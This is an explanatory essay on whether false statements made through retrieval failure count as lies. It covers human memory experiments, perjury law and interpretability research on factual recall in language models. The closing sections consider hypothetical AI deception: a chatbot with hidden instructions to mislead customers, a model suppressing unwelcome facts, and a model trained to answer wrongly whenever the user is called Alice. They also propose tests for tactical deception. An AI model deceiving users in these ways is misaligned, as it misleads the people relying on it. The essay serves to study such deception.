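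The respondent who thinks of Noah but politely answers "two" has the truth in mind but doesn't intend to deceive, and he is not lying. Now suppose a participant wants to ruin the experiment, so she says "true" to every statement. She says it to the claim about the Atlantic without considering whether it is right. She is no more thinking of the Pacific than any other participant is, but she is trying to mislead the researcher, and it seems natural to say that she lied. One could object that she is bullshitting rather than lying, because she doesn't care which of her answers are false. Even so, her case suggests that a speaker can lie even when her belief about the truth is inactive.

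However, the intention to deceive can depend on retrieval. People can't set out to deceive someone about the oceans unless they expect what they say to be false, or at least adopt a policy of saying false things, as the saboteur does. The ordinary participant did neither. The truth did not come to mind when she chose her answer, so she could not have chosen that answer because it was false. Her failure to retrieve the truth therefore explains why she had no intention to deceive, and so why she did not lie. Dana, by contrast, had the truth in mind when she made up her story about Canada.

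### How deliberate liars use the truth

Deliberate liars usually retrieve the truth. In *Lying relies on the truth* (2014), Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere tested whether liars use it to construct the lie. Twenty-six students at Ghent University answered simple questions, such as "Are you a student?", by pressing a "yes" or "no" key as quickly and accurately as they could. The colour of the question's last word told them whether to lie. A distractor they were supposed to ignore appeared above and below that word. It was the true answer, the false answer or a row of hash signs.

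A liar who goes straight to the false answer should find it helpful to see that answer on the screen. But a liar who first works out the truth and then reverses it should do better on seeing the true answer, even though it names the wrong key. The students' results matched the second prediction:

| Task | True answer shown | False answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 1,094 ms, 8.1% errors | 1,145 ms, 9.6% errors |
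| Lying | 1,289 ms, 11.2% errors | 1,311 ms, 15.6% errors |

A student lying about being a student had to press "no", and on average did so 22 milliseconds faster when the distractor on the screen was "YES", the true answer, than when it was "NO". Lies were faster still, at 1,263 milliseconds, when the distractor was a row of hash signs, so the true answer sped up lying only relative to the false one. Debey and colleagues reply that hash signs make a poor baseline because they are neither words nor possible answers and may take less effort to process.

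In a second experiment, they varied how often the distractor was the true answer, and analysed the results of 49 students. When the distractor was true on 75% of trials, which gave the students a reason to attend to it, students lied 71 milliseconds faster with a true distractor than with a false one. When it was true on only 25% of trials, the difference was 11 milliseconds and not statistically significant. We would expect this if the students were using the distractors to recall the true answer.

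Debey and colleagues also describe earlier evidence that liars activate the truth. Duran and colleagues had people answer questions by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards "yes" or "no", and found that liars' arm movements were drawn towards the true answer. When Walczyk and colleagues asked people how they lied, 76% said they gave the opposite of the truth for yes/no questions, and 70% said they used the truth to help them think of a lie for open-ended questions. These self-reports are weaker evidence, because people may be wrong about how they produce their answers.

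All this evidence fits the idea that liars usually have the truth active while constructing a lie. But Debey's students lied on instruction, to researchers who already knew the answers, so on some definitions they were not lying. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* cites a meta-analysis of 114 studies with 3,307 participants, which found large differences in reaction time between lying and telling the truth. However, it notes that these studies leave out the liar's own decision to lie.

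Debey and colleagues suggest that after extensive practice a question might bring up the lie directly, without the liar retrieving the truth first. If so, seeing the false answer should help a practised liar more than seeing the true one. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) discusses evidence that training can reduce the extra effort of lying. *When deception becomes easy* offers a similar interpretation of an experiment in which some participants lied on 75% of trials and others on only 25%. But practice might make lying easier by helping people retrieve the truth faster, so reduced effort does not show that practised liars skip this step.

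Even if every lie in these experiments depended on retrieving the truth, the definition of lying would not require it. Debey and colleagues count a response as deceptive because it is incompatible with the truth, and then investigate how people produce it. If the definition included retrieval, they would have had nothing to test, and their suggestion about practised liars would be a contradiction instead of a sensible hypothesis about people like Dana.

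### Knowing without realising it

People are sometimes aware that they have failed to retrieve a fact. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone can't produce a word but feels sure that they know it. Psychologists study the broader "feeling of knowing" by asking people who have failed to recall an answer whether they think they know it, and then testing whether they do. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) list three kinds of test that earlier researchers used. Most asked people to recognise the answer among alternatives, some gave its first letter as a clue, and a few asked them to try again.

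Someone who knows a name but can't recall it is telling the truth when they say "I can't remember her name", even though they might recognise it at once. If they try a name and get it wrong, they are mistaken rather than lying, although what they said contradicts what they have stored in memory.

The reverse can also happen. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) summarises an example from Colin Radford's 1966 paper *Knowledge—By Examples*. A student named Jean is certain that he knows no English history. Asked for the dates of various events, he feels that he is guessing but gets many right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. To his surprise, he concludes that he knew some history after all.

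If Jean did know, an earlier statement that he knew no English history would have been false, but it would not have been a lie, even on the dispositional view of lying. He has a stored belief that Elizabeth died in 1603, but no stored belief that he knows the date. His denial is about his own knowledge, and he believes it whether or not he is thinking about it. The Moses illusion is different because people who accept the question's mistake contradict a fact they have stored.

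Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested how non-philosophers judge a similar case, in which Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death for an exam but panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left. Her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", thinking that she is guessing. In one group of students, 87% said that Kate knew the date, but only 37% of a separate group said that she believed it.

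In *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) argue that Kate lacks only the occurrent belief. The date is stored in her memory, and it is presumably no accident that she guessed correctly. They compare her panic to the packaging around a fragile glass, which stops the glass from breaking but does not make it less fragile. They first repeated the survey, asking each person about both knowledge and belief, and about half said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it. When they worded the question to bring out the dispositional sense of belief, people's answers fitted the view that anyone who knows something also believes it.

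This is a good defence of dispositional belief, but it makes the dispositional view of lying harder to accept. In a control version of the story, Kate writes "1613". Her answer is no longer evidence that she believes the right date, but the date is still in her memory and panic still blocks it. If she has the dispositional belief in both versions, then her answer to the examiner in the second contradicts what she believes, yet it would be absurd to call her a liar. Even if a guess in an exam is not really an assertion, the problem remains for people who give a wrong answer without feeling any doubt.

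Another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, reads that a bridge on his route to work is closed and plans a detour. The next morning he is enjoying his music and misses the turn for the detour. If a passenger asked about the route and Ben replied, "Over the bridge, as usual," he would be confidently and honestly mistaken, like Ravi. In the survey, 67% said Ben knew the bridge was closed, and 50% said he believed it.

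One could instead deny that Ben fully believes the bridge is closed. Rose and Schaffer describe Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's proposal that knowing requires the capacity to access a piece of information, while believing also requires a tendency to use it consistently. If that is right, some people who fail to retrieve a fact know it without fully believing it, and the dispositional view need not count them as liars. But someone who uses a fact reliably and overlooks it once, as in the Moses illusion, surely still believes it.

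### Failed recall under oath

Courts have to distinguish lies from failures of memory. The main federal perjury statute in the United States, section 1621, covers witnesses who willfully state under oath something material that they do not "believe to be true". If "believe" had only its active sense, this wording, like Thomas Carson's condition for lying, would cover people who were just not thinking about what they said.

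False testimony that results from a failure to recall is not perjury, because perjury must be willful. The usual definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), which concerned a woman who had denied at her trial that she dealt in cocaine. A witness commits perjury by giving false testimony on a material matter, willfully intending to do so, "rather than as a result of confusion, mistake, or faulty memory". The Court noted that the federal definition had not materially changed for over a century.

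A related statute, section 1623, instead requires the witness to act "knowingly", as the Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2010) explains. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*, the two standards are virtually identical in practice, and prosecutors can't prove the required intent if the witness believed the statement when making it. Ravi could therefore testify that the meeting was on Monday without committing perjury, even though the correct day was stored in his memory.

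Excluding confusion, mistake and faulty memory from perjury does not mean that perjurers must have the truth in mind as they speak. If Dana said under oath that she had lived in Canada, her lawyer might argue that the prison never crossed her mind. But the exclusion would not protect her, because her memory has not failed and her answer would come from a decision to deceive people.

Some witnesses pretend that their memory has failed. "I don't recall" is a statement about the witness's memory, so it can be false even if the witness says nothing untrue about the event. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that prosecutors must prove that the witness once knew the fact and still remembered it when testifying. They can do so by showing that little time had passed since the event, that the witness remembered other events from the same time or earlier, or that the witness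 mentioned the event just before or after testifying.

This evidence is circumstantial because nobody can observe a memory directly. In *Behrle v. United States* (1938), a witness admitted signing a statement but denied remembering any of the events in it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that his memory could not be proved directly, and upheld his conviction on circumstantial evidence. Under *United States v. Mathern*, the test is whether the witness "actually remembered or could not possibly have forgotten".

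Whether someone denied an event or denied remembering it can decide a case. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Chaplin* (1994), Chaplin, a builder, was asked whether he gave his father-in-law $8,000 on 23 October 1990. He replied, "I don't recall doing that, no." Perjury convictions normally require direct testimony from at least one witness, with corroboration, but courts make an exception for claims about memory. The court refused to apply the exception because the prosecutors had treated Chaplin's reply as a denial of the payment. It overturned his conviction on that charge because no witness had directly placed the payment on that date.

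Evidence that a witness could easily have recalled an event does not quite prove that it came to mind when the lawyer asked. The Moses illusion shows that people can fail to use a fact in answering one question that they would give in answer to another. But the lawyer's question usually describes the event itself, so it is a much better reminder of the event than a question about Moses is of Noah. A witness who talks freely in the corridor about a payment, and minutes later claims not to recall it when the lawyer gives its date and amount, is probably lying.

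## How a language model can store a fact and not retrieve it

A language model can state a fact in answer to one question and fail to use it in answer to another, as people do when they fall for the Moses illusion. Researchers who have a model's weights can read every number it computes. They have used this access to work out how a model retrieves a fact and to find some of the places where retrieval goes wrong.

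### The steps of a successful retrieval

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that keeps a separate list of activations for each token of the text. In each layer, an attention component copies information from earlier tokens' lists to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) updates each list separately. The model chooses the next token using only the last token's list, so a fact has to reach that list to affect the choice.

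Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this process in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They used about 1,200 unfinished sentences per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completed with "Apple". Here, Beats Music is the subject and ownership is the relation.

The early layers gather information about the subject at its last token. To see what the activations there represented, Geva and colleagues used them to rank the model's vocabulary, applying the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token scores. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the MLP components in a run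 of early layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Most of the information therefore seems to come from the MLP weights.

The relation then reaches the last position, and later layers use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's activations. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the tokens that express the relation, the probability of the right answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers. Attention does most of the extracting. In 68% of the GPT-2 sentences, at least one attention component sent the last position an update whose top-ranked token was the answer. In the subject's activations, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average. Gathering information about the subject is therefore not enough to produce the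 answer, because the model must also select one attribute from a great many.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a newer model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximated its activations with features that people can interpret, and traced how the features affected one another. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had retrieved the fact that Dallas is in Texas and used it, although Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

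These examples were selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing.

### Where retrieval can fail

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so they did not observe retrieval failing. But each step they describe could plausibly fail. For example, a model might be asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk (Oasis). The early layers might not add Oasis to the activations at "Boardwalk", perhaps because the model mostly associates the word with seaside walkways. If they do, the last position might receive information about a Manchester band but not about a first gig, and the later layers might then extract the Stone Roses instead. Even if they extract Oasis, another band's name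 could still score higher.

Lindsey and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a model that fails to find an answer often gives a false one instead of saying that it doesn't know. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. When the researchers activated its "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport.

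The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Haiku may never have learned the titles of Karpathy's papers, so this may not be a retrieval failure. But if recognising a subject is enough to make a model answer, it will also answer when it has stored the relevant fact but failed to retrieve it.

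### Measuring what models store and what they recall

Calderon and colleagues measured such failures from models' answers alone, so they could include models whose weights are secret. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Answers that are right but too vague, such as "a club in Manchester", count as neither, as do refusals.

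A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. One task is to complete the passage's last sentence, and the other is to answer a question placed after the passage. Calderon and colleagues say a model knows a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on each of the four questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions ask for the club and two ask for the band, with different wording in each pair. The table gives invented results for the Boardwalk fact.

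| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Neither | g(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the Wikipedia sentence | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Answer a question after the passage | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Where did Oasis play its first gig? | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The same question, reworded | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same question, reworded | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |

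This model counts as encoding the fact because it passes the first task, but it doesn't count as knowing the fact because it fails both questions about the band. Two of its eight answers to the first of those questions are still "Oasis", so a model can sometimes retrieve a fact even when it fails the test for knowing it.

Calderon and colleagues then repeated the four questions with "thinking", meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the model's grades rise to 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.63. It now passes all four questions, so it knows the fact only with thinking. If only four of its eight answers to the last question had been right, its grade would have been exactly 0.5, and it would have failed.

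A fact has one of five profiles, depending on whether the model encodes it, knows it without thinking and knows it with thinking. The table shows how common each profile was in two of the strongest models at the time and in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model with public weights.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
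| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When they answered without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts although it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Larger models store more but do not necessarily recall a larger share of what they store. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

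The recall test is strict, which explains part of this gap. If every test were an independent trial with a 90% chance of success, a model would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller. On just the two questions that follow the order of the Wikipedia passage, GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of the facts it encoded.

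Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. Another cause is the reversal curse, in which a model that learned a fact in one direction struggles to produce it in the other. In multiple-choice tests, however, the models recognised the answers to reversed questions about as easily as the answers to questions in the original direction. Rewording a question made no significant difference overall.

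In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Their questions take only one step to answer, so the model has little to deduce. Thinking also made these models' correct answers more consistent, which suggests that it did not help merely by varying the answers and giving the models more chances to hit on the right one. Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to answer correctly every time.

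### Supplying the first token

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and a wrong first token can commit it to a wrong answer. To test how often this happens, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. If "Oasis" consists of the tokens "O" and "asis", for example, the model receives "O" and has to produce the rest. The title compares these errors to tip-of-the-tongue states, which people can often resolve on hearing the word's first sound.

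The researchers tested 16 models with between 270 million and 72 billion weights. On English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, this single token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three least accurate models. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the improvement did not come merely from starting the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined.

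However, the cue also carries information. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that it begins with "P". A model might do the same, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the fact.

Sok and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from guessing with a crossed-cue control. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a city, and tested each question with the start of its own answer and with the start of its partner's. They used only pairs for which the model had given the two starts similar probabilities, and only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. If the cue only provided information, the model should continue "L" for London as confidently as "P" for Paris. Instead, four models continued the correct start more confidently on 60–67% of questions, compared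 with 50% by chance.

This is good evidence that some of the corrections draw on stored knowledge. The preference is modest, though, so we cannot infer from the control what share of the corrected errors were retrieval failures.

As further evidence, Sok and colleagues had models reason about each question 16 times without a cue. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly at least once on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. Sok and colleagues treat one success in 16 attempts as a sign that the model encodes the fact. This standard is more lenient than that of Calderon and colleagues, who don't allow reasoning when testing for encoding because a model might work out or guess a fact it has not stored.

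To find the correct start, Sok and colleagues tried 36 first characters with Llama 3.1 8B and kept whichever one the model continued most confidently. This helped little, because the model continued the correct start more confidently than most of the others but usually less confidently than its own wrong one.

### Answers a model recognises but does not give

*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), compared what a model's activations reveal about an answer with how likely the model is to give it. They took about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They scored every answer in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another came from a probe, a small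 classifier trained to estimate whether an answer was correct from the model's activations after it had processed the question and that answer together.

The researchers measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer scored higher. In their example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones formed eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranked above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranked above none, so the model scored 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones and scored 8/8.

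Across three models, the probe's score averaged 40% higher than the best score from the models' outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. However, the probe was given the correct answer, so it tested recognition. Its success shows that the weights contain enough information to tell "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" when both are supplied, but not that "Volvo Buses" was active while the model was answering "BMW". Similarly, a student who picks the right option on a multiple-choice exam may not have been able to think of it unaided.

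According to Gekhman and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues had earlier used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers that a model had generated. The probe can choose the right answer only if the model generated it at least once. In those cases the model could produce the right answer, although it usually gave another.

### Degrees of non-retrieval

"Not retrieved" can therefore mean several things. At one extreme, the weights store the fact, but nothing in the activations favours the right answer, Oasis, over any other band when the model replies. This may be true of the answers that models never produced in 1,000 attempts, but nobody can be certain. A poor probe might miss a trace that is there, and even a very unlikely answer may have left one in the middle layers.

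In other cases the model has a weak trace of the fact and gives the right answer a small probability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, to reward a model's own rare correct answers. The model then recalled facts reliably, and the paper concludes that the training improved access to stored facts without adding new ones. This method can work only if the model sometimes produces the right answer by itself. A small probability does not prove that there is a trace, because a model guessing among Manchester bands will sometimes answer "Oasis" by luck.

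Sok and colleagues' results also suggest that retrieval can fail to different degrees. The cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the first token of the correct answer had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand.

At the other extreme, the right answer is represented but outcompeted. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a different paper with the same main title, looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They counted it as readable if the activations favoured it over the first tokens of other answers of the same type. They then checked whether the model also gave it the highest final score. This depends on the margin

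M = score of the right answer's first token − score of its strongest competitor.

If "Oasis" scores 11 and "Stone" scores 12, for example, the margin is −1 and the model starts to name the wrong band. In a substantial share of failures, Ruscio and Thompson could read the right token in the middle layers even though another token scored highest at the end. Three different methods of reading the activations gave the same result. Models also tend to give frequent tokens higher scores whatever the question, which can favor a common word over the right one.

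In most of the models, raising the activations' support for the right first token to the level typical of correct answers was enough to make it the top-ranked token in most failures. But the model usually still got the rest of the answer wrong, so a readable first token does not mean that the whole answer was ready. Ruscio and Thompson do not claim that a model knows or believes what they can read from its activations.

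They also found that a model gave some facts correctly with one prompt format but not with another. Copying some activations from the successful run into the failed one increased support for the right answer. Both runs used the same weights, so the failure was not due to a missing fact. Format can evidently affect whether a model retrieves a particular fact, even if rewording makes little difference on average, as Calderon and colleagues found.

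A model can also give a wrong answer because it divides the right answer's probability among several ways of writing it. If a model gives "NYC" 25%, "New York" 20% and "Boston" 30%, New York has 45% in total, but the model is most likely to write "Boston". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions made a substantial share of their errors while giving the right answer considerable probability. Such errors became more common as models grew larger, and they differed from comparable correct answers in how the model spread its probability across wordings.

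A model can also retrieve a fact too late. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine the initials of a phrase and explain how to make what they spelled. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to explain before it refused. It had produced the letters separately, without representing the whole word, and features for dangerous requests affected the reply only after the model had written about making a bomb. Similarly, a model could name the Stone Roses and retrieve the fact about Oasis a sentence later.

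A model may give a false answer while its activations represent the true one, either because it is deliberately contradicting the truth or because the true answer was outcompeted. These cases are hard to tell apart. For example, a model might name the Stone Roses while its activations represent Oasis because it was instructed to mislead quiz contestants, or, without any such instruction, because "Stone" received a higher score than "Oasis". Finding the true answer in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model used it to choose a false one.

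## Whether the model's false assertion is a lie

A model can contradict a fact stored in its weights without retrieving that fact. Whether the false assertion is a lie depends on whether the model believes the stored fact, and on what else lying requires.

### Whether an encoded fact is a belief

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a thinker has already formed, from dispositions to believe. He classed tacit beliefs, such as the belief that there are fewer than nine planets, as only dispositions to believe.

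An encoded fact seems to count as a belief by this standard, because training has already put it into the weights. But some encoded facts are much easier to elicit than others. One model might name Oasis in reply to most questions about the Boardwalk but fail on one awkward wording. Another might produce "Oasis" only when the prompt reproduces the Wikipedia passage leading up to the name. Both models would pass Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding the fact.

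According to Rose and Schaffer, Kate's panic in the exam masked her belief about the date without removing it. The model that fails on one wording resembles her, since an awkward question could mask its belief too.

Masking doesn't explain the model that needs the Wikipedia passage, because that model fails on every ordinary question, not only in unusual circumstances. It resembles someone who can supply the next word of a hymn in a language they don't understand. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something typically involves a disposition to treat it as true in any reasoning where it matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds dispositions to be surprised if it turns out to be false and to rely on it when making plans. A model that can only finish one passage has almost none of these dispositions, so it is more accurate to say that the model stores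 the fact than that it believes it.

Many encoded facts fall between these extremes. A model with the reversal curse may reliably say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Schwitzgebel argues that when people sincerely judge something to be true but don't generally act accordingly, it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. The same description fits a model that uses a fact in only one direction.

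Even if a model believes the fact about Oasis, its belief that the Stone Roses answer is false is probably tacit, so Audi would call it only a disposition to believe. But if lying required a fully formed belief that the statement is false, some human liars wouldn't count as lying either. A child who ate the last biscuit and blames the dog may have thought only that she ate it, without forming the separate belief that the dog didn't. It makes more sense to count a stored belief when the statement's falsehood follows from it in one easy step.

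### Whether attributing beliefs predicts what models do

Interpretationists judge what a system believes by how it behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Dennett's version, on which a system believes something if attributing that belief captures a pattern in what the system does. For example, we can say that Heddy believes a hurricane may be coming because this makes sense of her boarding up windows and stocking up on food.

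*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether such attributions work for models. Its researchers used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models had to decide whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and then predicted the others. For a yes/no decision, they assumed that

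log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × log[z / (1 − z)],

where P is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are fitted to each prompt, with β above zero. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 0 and β is 2, for example, a degree of belief of 0.6 gives a 69% chance of "yes", and 0.8 gives 94%.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The best models could also report their own degree of belief well. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers combined.

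This is good evidence that capable models have something like stable beliefs about the cases in front of them. However, each prompt contained the details of the case, such as the patient's data or the transcript of the game, so the model did not have to retrieve one particular fact from its weights. Calderon and colleagues' questions did require that, and even strong models often answered one question correctly and a closely related one wrongly. If we assumed that such a model believed Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, we would predict some of its replies correctly and others incorrectly.

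An interpretationist could still attribute the belief to a model that usually retrieves the fact, and treat the failure as an exception. If the model retrieves the fact only about half the time, there may be no right answer about whether it has the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept that two incompatible sets of attributions can fit someone's behaviour equally well.

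### How the definitions classify the four replies

Suppose a model says that the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, when in fact Oasis did. The model may lack the fact about Oasis, retrieve it and contradict it, fail to retrieve it through an ordinary error, or fail to retrieve it because something steers the reply away from it. The table applies five accounts of the state of mind that lying requires to these four cases. It assumes that the reply is an assertion and that the model meets any other conditions for lying.

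| What the liar needs | Fact missing | Innocent failure to retrieve | Fact retrieved and contradicted | Steered failure to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored belief that the statement is false | No lie: the model has no belief to contradict | Lie, if the encoded fact is a belief | Lie: the model contradicts what it stores | Lie, if the encoded fact is a belief |
| A judgement, while speaking, that it is false | No lie: the model has no fact to judge by | No lie: the truth is not active | Lie, if the active "Oasis" amounts to a judgement | No lie: the truth is not active |
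| A disposition to dissent from it | No lie: reflection would not bring out the truth | Depends on whether reflection would bring out the truth | Lie: the model would reject its own answer | Depends on whether the model reflects in its role or outside it |
| A choice of words made in the light of its falsehood | No lie: the falsehood played no part | No lie: the falsehood played no part | Lie, if the model used "Oasis" to pick a wrong answer | Lie only if an earlier choice took the falsehood into account |
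| No belief that it is true | Lie, unless the model believes its guess | Lie, unless the model believes its answer | Lie: the model does not believe its answer | Lie, unless the role has changed what the model believes |

A model that lacks the fact is not lying under any view that requires a liar to disbelieve the statement. It can count as lying only under Thomas Carson's weaker condition, in the last row, which would also count many people's confident guesses as lies.

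The views also agree about a model that retrieves "Oasis" and uses it to mislead someone. They can disagree if the true answer was active but "Stone" received a higher score. On the intermediate view (fourth row), this is not a lie, because the truth had no influence on the choice. On the judgement view, it depends on whether an active trace of "Oasis" is a judgement. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that representations, in the philosophical sense, are parts of a system whose function is to encode information and so to drive suitable behaviour. A trace that researchers can read but the model never uses may not meet this condition.

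*Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (2018) points out that some philosophers use "occurrent" for conscious beliefs and others for active ones, conscious or not. If lying requires a conscious judgement, nobody can say whether a model has lied without first settling whether models are conscious. The active sense avoids this problem and suits language models better.

The views differ more sharply on the innocent failure. If a stored belief is enough for a lie, the model lies whenever it says something false because it failed to retrieve what it believes, just as Ravi would have lied about his Monday meeting. This result is unwelcome for people and worse for models, which fail to recall encoded facts so often that a large share of their ordinary mistakes would be lies. It is better to conclude that the model has made an error about something it believes.

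### Reflexes and replies chosen for their effect

When something steers a model away from the truth, the first question is whom the reply is for. If a user asks the model to speak as a fan who credits the Stone Roses with everything, the user knows the answer is a performance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that actors and novelists knowingly produce falsehoods but expect their audience to recognise them as fiction. It is different if a company gives its chatbot the same role in hidden instructions and a customer takes the answer at face value.

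People sometimes avoid thinking about the truth so that they don't have to deny it. Suppose a landlord once read a report of damp in a flat. When a tenant asks about damp, he says there is none and avoids thinking back. He must have some sense of what he would remember, or he would have no reason to avoid it. His stored belief therefore influences his answer even if he never recalls the report, and he seems to be lying, or very close to it.

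A model could do something similar if part of its computation detected that a fact was unwelcome and stopped later layers from retrieving it. But a model playing a fan may answer "the Stone Roses" because that is what fans of the band say, without suppressing any fact. In both cases the model would give the same reply without "Oasis" becoming active, but only the suppression resembles what the landlord did.

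Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception, adapting a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals. In passive deception, an entity misleads others simply by being what it is, as a stick insect does. In conditioned deception, it responds to a cue by instinct or training. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden even when it doesn't need the toilet. In tactical deception, an entity acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone else's mind, as a bluffing poker player does.

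Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably just giving a trained response and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Training might even have changed which answer the model takes to be right when the name appears, in which case it would not disbelieve its reply.

They suggest testing for tactical deception by changing what the hearer seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. The equivalent test for the Boardwalk would be to tell the model that the user already knows about Oasis, or that the user will believe the opposite of whatever it says. The model's answer should change if it is trying to mislead, and stay the same if the answer is a reflex.

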